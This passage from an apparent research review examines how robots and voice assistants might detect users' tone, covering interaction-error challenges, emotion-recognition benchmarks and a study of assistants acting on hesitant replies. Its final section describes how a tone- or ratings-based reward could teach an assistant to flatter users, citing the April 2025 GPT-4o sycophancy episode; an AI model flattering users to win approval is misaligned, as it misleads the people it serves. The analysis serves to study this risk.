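| Always answers "no" | 83%, 0.45 | 77%, 0.43 | 66%, 0.40 |
| Organisers' baseline | 71%, 0.54 | 73%, 0.57 | 68%, 0.42 |
| Pramanick and Rossi | 82%, 0.46 | 76%, 0.45 | 68%, 0.42 |
| Janssens and colleagues, best models | 80%, 0.52 | 77%, 0.50 | 69%, 0.54 |

A program that never reported a mistake would have been more accurate than any of these. Janssens and colleagues found that several of their trained models, including the one they list as their best for awkwardness, behaved much like this and answered "no" almost all the time.

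Wachowiak, Tisnikar and colleagues (2024) won with *A Time Series Classification Pipeline for Detecting Interaction Ruptures in HRI*. They give no scores in the abstract, but report that their program relied heavily on data about who spoke when, and that posture data made it perform worse. Data about who spoke when capture turn-taking rather than tone. If a mistake is an interruption or a failure to answer, the sequence of turns may reveal it even when the person's voice doesn't change.

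The organisers did not publish a baseline without sound, so their results can't show what the voice added. *VITA* (2023) describes an earlier detector, built for a robotic coach, that used both face and voice but left out body movements because previous work had found that they didn't help. Pramanick and Rossi used sound measurements that mixed the robot's voice with the person's, and they suspect that this mixing made the measurements less useful for detecting mistakes. Testing their program without sound would have removed both voices.

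The second competition used livelier conversations. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) provided almost 16 hours of data from 42 people talking to a social robot or a voice assistant, both powered by large language models. In the 101 sessions, the machine made 414 errors, departing from its design, and users interrupted 224 times to correct something they hadn't expected. This time the data included the words, so a good score could come from what people said.

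The organisers' baseline detected 39.5% of the machine's errors and raised 163 false alarms in 20 test sessions. It detected 29.03% of the users' corrections, with 97 false alarms. The text gives an F1 of 0.29 for corrections, but the table gives 0.13. The table is probably right, because 29.03% fits 9 corrections out of 31, which leaves 22 undetected:

F1 = 2 × 9 / (2 × 9 + 97 + 22) = 0.13

If a learner subtracted a point at every alarm, 97 of its 106 punishments would come when the user hadn't tried to correct anything. Two teams beat this baseline, but Cao and colleagues don't report the teams' scores.

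The 2026 competition used webcam videos of people's faces. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes two tasks: detecting whether a person is watching a video of a failure, and predicting whether they expect an unfinished action to end badly. The baselines used only images. On the first task, the baseline's macro F1 was 0.50, compared with about 0.46 for always answering "failure". On the second, the baseline scored 0.56 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. Three teams did better on at least one task, but their scores are again unpublished. None of these baselines tests tone, but their results suggest that the face isn't an easy substitute for tone.

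### Reactions that are easy to misread

If a household robot puts a cup in the sink and its owner says nothing, the owner may be satisfied or may be distracted by a phone call. In the art study, 51% of the clips without speech were neutral, 41% were positive and 8% were negative. A robot with a camera could tell many of these apart by the listener's nods, but one with only a microphone could not. Cao and colleagues also note that users didn't react to every error.

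Laughter is no easier to interpret. If a robot drops a cup and its owner laughs, a recogniser might classify her high, loud voice as delight at what the robot did. Axelsson and Skantze found laughing faces in 8.8% of positive clips and 10.9% of negative ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Smiles were also about equally common in both. They measured laughter only as a facial expression, so its sound might still distinguish amusement from approval.

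A bad mood can have nothing to do with the robot. An owner who has just received a parking fine may say "thank you" coldly when the robot puts the cup in the right place. The 2024 competition offers an indirect measurement, because annotators marked awkwardness and robot mistakes separately. Mistakes took up 6,719 seconds of the recordings, awkwardness 7,057, and either one 11,417. The time with both was therefore

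6,719 + 7,057 − 11,417 = 2,359 seconds

When a person seemed awkward, the robot was making a mistake 33% of the time, compared with 16% of the time overall. Awkwardness is therefore a weak sign of a mistake. Some of the remaining awkwardness may have been a delayed reaction to a mistake, and some may have come from the exercises themselves. The competition's labels don't show which moods people brought with them, so the example of the parking fine is plausible but wasn't measured.

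Sarcasm may also be a problem, but these studies did not label it. If a robot spills water on the carpet and its owner says "Oh, lovely" in a flat voice, a robot that learns only from the words will treat the mistake as approved. Tone of voice might not correct this error, because sarcastic speakers may not use one consistent intonation.

These recordings also don't show how often a robot would respond to speech meant for someone else. The problem hardly arose in the art study and the first two competitions, which recorded one person at a time with a machine. In a home, the owner might shout "Absolutely not!" to a child who wants ice cream just as the robot correctly shelves a cup. Even a robot that recognised disapproval perfectly would mistake this for a response to its own action unless it could also tell whom she was addressing.

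These reactions may become harder to detect as people get used to the robot. Pramanick and Rossi cite a study in which users became less expressive during long-term interaction. A program trained on an owner's first week with a robot might misclassify her later, quieter annoyance as indifference.

### Knowing what to change

A robot can stop, apologise or ask a question once it detects that something went wrong, but to learn from the reaction it also has to identify which behaviour to avoid. The competition labels are too coarse to show which one. Janssens and colleagues calculate that a continuous stretch labelled as a robot mistake lasted 9.5 seconds on average, and a stretch labelled as awkwardness 15 seconds. A robot that starts a new action every half second would start 19 actions in the first and 30 in the second.

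If the robot spread a punishment evenly over 19 actions and only one was a mistake, about 95% of the punishment would go to the other 18. Over many lessons, the robot would stop avoiding harmless actions that it also performs at other times, but it would keep avoiding any action that always accompanies the mistake. For example, if it always turns left before putting a cup in the sink, it would learn to avoid turning left there too.

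The 2025 competition didn't require precise timing either. It counted a detection as correct if it overlapped the labelled error at all, with an extra second allowed at each end. So a program could win without locating the action that caused the reaction.

The art study avoids most of this credit assignment problem because each reaction follows a single line from the robot. But the robot still has to work out what was wrong with the line. It may have been too quiet, or the listener may have heard it but not understood it. The listener's pitch could rise in a question about either problem, whereas the words "I can't hear you" show that the robot should repeat the line more loudly.

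Sanoubari and colleagues suggest that a robot could use a reprimanding tone as punishment in reinforcement learning, but they didn't test this. Until a robot can connect the tone to a particular action, it could pause when it hears the tone and ask, "Should I have put the cup somewhere else?" It would then learn from the owner's answer. If it had mistaken her tone for a reprimand, she would have to answer an unnecessary question, but the robot wouldn't learn something wrong.

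## Voice assistants: hearing dissatisfaction and acting on it

A voice assistant can easily ask a user what is wrong, but it first has to detect that something is wrong, and many can't do this from tone. *Reading the Mood Behind Words* (Jeong, Na and colleagues, 2026) points out that most conversational agents in virtual reality convert speech to text before a language model chooses a reply, which discards the tone. An assistant can keep the tone information by having a separate recogniser pass a label such as "angry" to the language model, or by giving the language model the audio itself.

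### Emotion recognition on podcasts

Researchers now test recognisers on podcasts, where people speak naturally instead of acting for an experiment. Listeners rate the arousal and valence of each clip from 1 to 7, and the program predicts their average rating. The usual score is the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC:

CCC = 2 r s₁ s₂ / [s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²]

Here r is the ordinary correlation between predictions and ratings, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages. A perfect program scores 1, and one whose predictions are unrelated to the ratings scores 0. The CCC is also lower when a program ranks the clips correctly but rates them all too high. If both standard deviations are 1 and every prediction is exactly one point too high, the correlation is 1 but the CCC is 0.67.

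Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, describe the system that won a 2025 competition on these ratings. It scored 0.683 for arousal and 0.642 for valence, so it recognized valence almost as well as arousal. In Eyben and colleagues' tests nine years earlier, recognition of arousal was about 30 percentage points above chance, and recognition of valence only about 16.

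In some tests, models still recognize valence less accurately than arousal. *EMO-Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that tracks emotion continuously through podcast conversations, with a concordance correlation coefficient of 0.554 for arousal and 0.449 for valence.

Naming the emotion is harder. *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that won the other half of the same competition. It combined 14 models, most of which used a transcript as well as the sound. The system picked the correct emotion out of eight 43.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. That figure may understate how useful the system would be for teaching, because a learner doesn't need to distinguish anger from contempt or disgust if all three count as disapproval.

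### Valence from the words

A program that predicts valence accurately may be using the words, so its accuracy doesn't show that it can recognise approval in a tone of voice. Lertpetchpun and colleagues compared the same model with and without a transcript. On their validation data, adding the transcript raised the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) from 0.653 to 0.669 for arousal and from 0.700 to 0.733 for valence. The gain for valence was about twice as large.

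Even the version without a transcript may have picked up the words from the audio. Modern emotion recognisers usually start from a large neural network already trained on speech, typically to improve speech-to-text. Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, tested one by synthesising speech with neutral prosody and changing only the text. The valence predictions followed the sentiment of the words and reacted to negations, while the arousal predictions did neither. Words that change the strength of a statement, such as "very" or "slightly", did not affect the valence predictions.

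This is useful for judging a caller's mood, but it adds little for a robot that already has a transcript. Such a recogniser could still classify sarcasm as praise.

Results in other languages fit this explanation. Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, trained a recogniser on about 100 hours of natural Taiwanese Mandarin. It reached a CCC of 0.554 for arousal but only 0.271 for valence. They suspect the cause is their starting network, which was trained mostly on English speech, but say this is hard to verify. A network trained on many English words but few Mandarin ones would have to predict valence from the sound alone. The Mandarin labels could also be less reliable, since some clips had only three raters.

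Arousal transferred more easily. Halmai and Gosztolya also trained a recogniser on English and adapted it to Mandarin. Two hours of Mandarin speech were enough to match the 100-hour Mandarin model on arousal, but valence took 20 hours. A manufacturer could therefore probably sell the same excitement detector in several countries, but would need much more local speech to tell whether the excitement was pleasant.

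Tone carries information about attitude even when the words are neutral. *SpeechSense* (2026) tested this with sentences whose text doesn't reveal the speaker's attitude. After training on such sentences, the best model that used the sound was right 56.95% of the time, and the best text-only model 26.76%. The low text-only score confirms that the words revealed little, so the difference must come mainly from the voice.

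### Can audio language models describe a voice?

A language model that accepts audio could in principle consider tone, words and situation together. Wang, Liu and colleagues (*EmotionThinker*, 2026) tested whether one such model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, could detect the basic features of prosody. They asked it questions about 1,000 utterances, such as whether the pitch was high or which word the speaker stressed. Then they trained it on about 500 hours of speech, mostly with exercises of this kind, and tested it again.

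| Feature | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25.7% | 75.1% |
| Speed | 29.9% | 68.7% |
| Energy | 27.7% | 69.4% |
| Intonation | 25.8% | 60.3% |
| Stress | 30.2% | 71.5% |

The paper doesn't report a chance level or the number of answer choices. Its training exercises used three levels each of pitch, speed and energy (low, medium and high), and it lists four detailed intonation patterns, such as rising and rising–falling. If the test used the same categories, guessing would score 33% on pitch, speed and energy and 25% on intonation, so the original model did no better than guessing on any of them.

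The improvement comes partly from practice with the test's definitions. Software had labelled the speech, and the test utterances came from the same dataset as the training exercises, so a model could gain many points just by learning where the software draws the line between "medium" and "high".

Emotion recognition hardly improved along with the scores on these questions. Average accuracy on four collections of emotional speech rose from 50.8% to 52.6%. It reached 68.9% only after Wang and colleagues added reinforcement learning, with one reward for naming the right emotion and another for explaining the answer well. All the versions they compared started from the model with prosody training, so the experiment can't show how much the prosody training contributed to the final score.

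### A hesitant "That could work..."

An assistant needs to respond differently when a user sounds dissatisfied, whether or not it can identify the pitch of the user's voice. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 480 scenarios in which a simulated user asks an assistant to help choose a service, such as a flight, a daycare centre or a tax adviser. The user has three needs, ranked by importance, that the first request doesn't mention. Only one of the 11 options is the best choice, so picking at random would succeed 9% of the time.

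In one scenario, the user asks for a cheap flight that must be nonstop and would ideally be short and in the daytime. Suppose the assistant suggests a flight that meets every need except daytime travel. In one version of the test, the user replies, "That could work, though I'd prefer to travel during the day." In the other, the user says only "That could work...", in a hesitant voice.

The hesitation shows that something is wrong but not what, so the assistant has to ask. In each of up to 20 turns, it can recommend an option, ask a question or confirm the current choice. A direct question about overnight travel would reveal the preference. A general question reveals only the most important unmet need, so the assistant can't learn all three by asking it once.

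A program with fixed rules decided what the simulated user would reveal and how satisfied the user was. A language model put this into words, and a speech synthesiser spoke them in a specified tone, such as "warm", "lukewarm" or "frustrated".

Two graduate students listened to 100 clips from each of two synthesisers and judged whether the user considered the matter settled. They were right 92% of the time with both synthesisers. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the study's main audio model, was right 85% of the time with one and 76% with the other. The same model did no better than guessing on Wang and colleagues' pitch questions, so a model may be able to use a tone that it can't describe.

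However, the words in the clips may have helped the model and the students. The clips came from the simulated conversations, in which users explicitly reject some options, and Liu and colleagues don't report how well anyone could do from the transcripts alone.

### One conversation about a security system

Liu and colleagues print two conversations to show what they want an assistant to do. The user rents out a home on Airbnb and wants a security system that respects guests' privacy. The user's three hidden needs are real-time alerts, control from a phone and easy installation. The assistant, a text model called Kimi K2.5, has only the transcript in the first conversation. In the second, it also receives a label with the user's true state.

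In the first, the assistant recommends a system for $49 a month. The user objects that they need real-time alerts, so the assistant suggests one for $119 that provides them. The user says, "Okay, sounds good", in a flat voice that the transcript doesn't record. The assistant confirms the order, although the system doesn't meet the user's need for easy installation.

In the second, the user makes the same objection to the $49 system, but the assistant also receives the label "frustrated". The assistant asks whether instant alerts would justify a higher price or a more complex setup. The user repeats that alerts matter, and the assistant recommends a $129 system that the owner can install using video guides, which is the best option and satisfies the user.

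The example is weaker evidence for the value of tone than it seems. The flat "Okay, sounds good" occurs only in the first conversation, so the second doesn't show how the assistant would have responded to that reply if it had the label. The user in the second conversation had already objected in words. That user also never mentioned installation, so the assistant may have found the best option partly by luck.

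### Detecting dissatisfaction without acting on it

This table shows how often two audio models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and the older Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, ended with the best option, averaged over all 480 scenarios.

| Information given to the assistant | Success when tone is the only sign | Success when the user states the need |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 14.3% | 52.3% |
| Audio | 15.9% | 51.7% |
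| Audio and transcript | 15.1% | 49.8% |
| Transcript and a general emotion label | 32.5% | 50.8% |
| Transcript and the model's own written inference | 39.6% | 51.1% |
| Transcript and the user's true state | 40.5% | 50.0% |

Adding the audio to the transcript raised success by less than one percentage point, but success rose to 39.6% when the same models worked in two steps. Each model first listened to the user and wrote a sentence about whether the matter seemed settled. It then used that sentence and the transcript, without the audio, to choose what to do. This worked almost as well as giving the model the true state.

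Liu and colleagues call this a gap between perception and action. The models could extract information from the audio when asked, but rarely used it when they had to choose an action directly. Even a label from an ordinary emotion recogniser more than doubled their success, so the information was apparently easier to use as text.

Besides recognising tone, the two-step method makes the assistant consider whether the user might be dissatisfied. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a version in which the model wrote its inference from the transcript alone, so they can't say how much of the gain came from the voice.

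An experiment with five text models suggests that the reminder matters. In 48 scenarios where only tone showed whether the user was satisfied, the models succeeded 34.8% of the time without a label and 68.1% with the correct one. When every label was "unresolved", regardless of the user's state, they succeeded 53.3% of the time. More than half of the gain therefore came from a label that contained no information about the user's tone. The correct labels added another 14.8 points, so knowing when the user was satisfied also helped.

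Results with the second synthesiser also suggest that accurate recognition isn't the whole explanation. With that synthesiser, Qwen2.5-Omni detected only 64% of the unsatisfied users in the listening test, compared with 84% with the first. Yet its success rate with the two-step method was almost the same with both, at 42.1% and 42.5%.

Across all scenarios, when the text models were given the true state, they asked 4.3 questions per conversation instead of 1.8 and settled on an inferior option in 26.7% of conversations instead of 69.7%. Their success rate rose from 26.9% to 63.7%.

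When the user put the need into words, a label giving the user's true state raised the text models' success only from 66.4% to 72.7% and gave the audio models no overall benefit. Most of the text models' gain came from polite replies that sounded like agreement but mentioned a minor preference. Both groups of models did better with a stated need and no label than with an unstated need and a perfect label, so an assistant that hears hesitation has good reason to get the user to say what is wrong.

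Real people may be harder to read than these simulated users. The synthesisers were instructed to sound hesitant or pleased, and the program ensured that hesitation always meant an unmet need. A real caller may hesitate because she is looking for her credit card. The results are also weak evidence about the best current assistants, because the two audio models date from 2024 and 2025 and have only about seven billion parameters each. A more capable model might act on the audio without writing anything down first.

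### From tone to training

None of these assistants learned from the user's tone. Liu and colleagues didn't train any models, and Wang and colleagues rewarded their assistant for naming the speaker's emotion, whether or not the speaker sounded pleased. A developer could turn tone into a reward by giving an assistant +1 for each recommendation the user seems to accept and −1 for each that leaves the user unsatisfied.

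Qwen2.5-Omni's errors in the listening test suggest how noisy this reward would be. Liu and colleagues scored only whether it classified the user as satisfied or unsatisfied, so each error would reverse the reward. With the first synthesiser, it correctly identified 86% of satisfied users and 84% of unsatisfied ones, so the average rewards would be +0.72 and −0.68. With the second, it identified 88% and 64%, so the averages would be +0.76 and only −0.28, and the assistant would receive praise for more than a third of its unsatisfactory recommendations.

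A perfect recogniser would have a different problem, because a user can be pleased with a bad answer. Suppose people ask an assistant to review their business plans. An honest review that points out a serious flaw gets a pleased tone 60% of the time, and a flattering one that ignores it gets a pleased tone 75% of the time. With perfect recognition, the average rewards are

honest: 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20

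flattering: 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50

At 85% accuracy they shrink to 0.14 and 0.35, but flattery still gets more reward. With a better recogniser, the assistant would only learn to flatter sooner.

Something like this happened with a simpler signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on these ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a trial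 with a small number of users had suggested that people liked it.

The episode is evidence that a reward based on users' approval can push a model towards pleasing them, even when the approval is recorded without error. Those ratings were button presses, though, so they don't show whether using tone of voice would make the problem worse or better. Tone might make it worse because it accompanies everything a user says, whereas people press a button only when they choose to. Tone might help if a user's voice reveals doubts about a flattering answer that she would have rated highly.

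People can also prefer an assistant that often misreads them. Jeong and colleagues asked 30 Korean students to speak scripted sentences to a virtual character in a happy, sad or angry voice. In one condition, the character's language model received an emotion label from a recogniser and responded with sympathy or enthusiasm. In the other, it received only the words. The recogniser detected 19.3% of the angry utterances, possibly because it was trained on English speech, but 28 of the 30 students preferred the character that used it. They may have liked the emotional replies more than the accuracy of the labels, since the other character often showed no empathy. A reward based on the students' preferences would have favoured the character with the recogniser, even though it missed most of the angry utterances.

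Developers could instead give an assistant the user's tone as information but reward it for something else. In Liu and colleagues' scenarios, success depends on whether the final choice meets the user's needs, regardless of how pleased the user sounds. An assistant rewarded for that success would have a reason to ask a question when the user hesitates, but no reason to flatter the user to prevent hesitation. Success is easy to measure in the simulation because the needs are written down in advance. With real users, a developer would have to find out later whether the flight or the security system had been the right choice.
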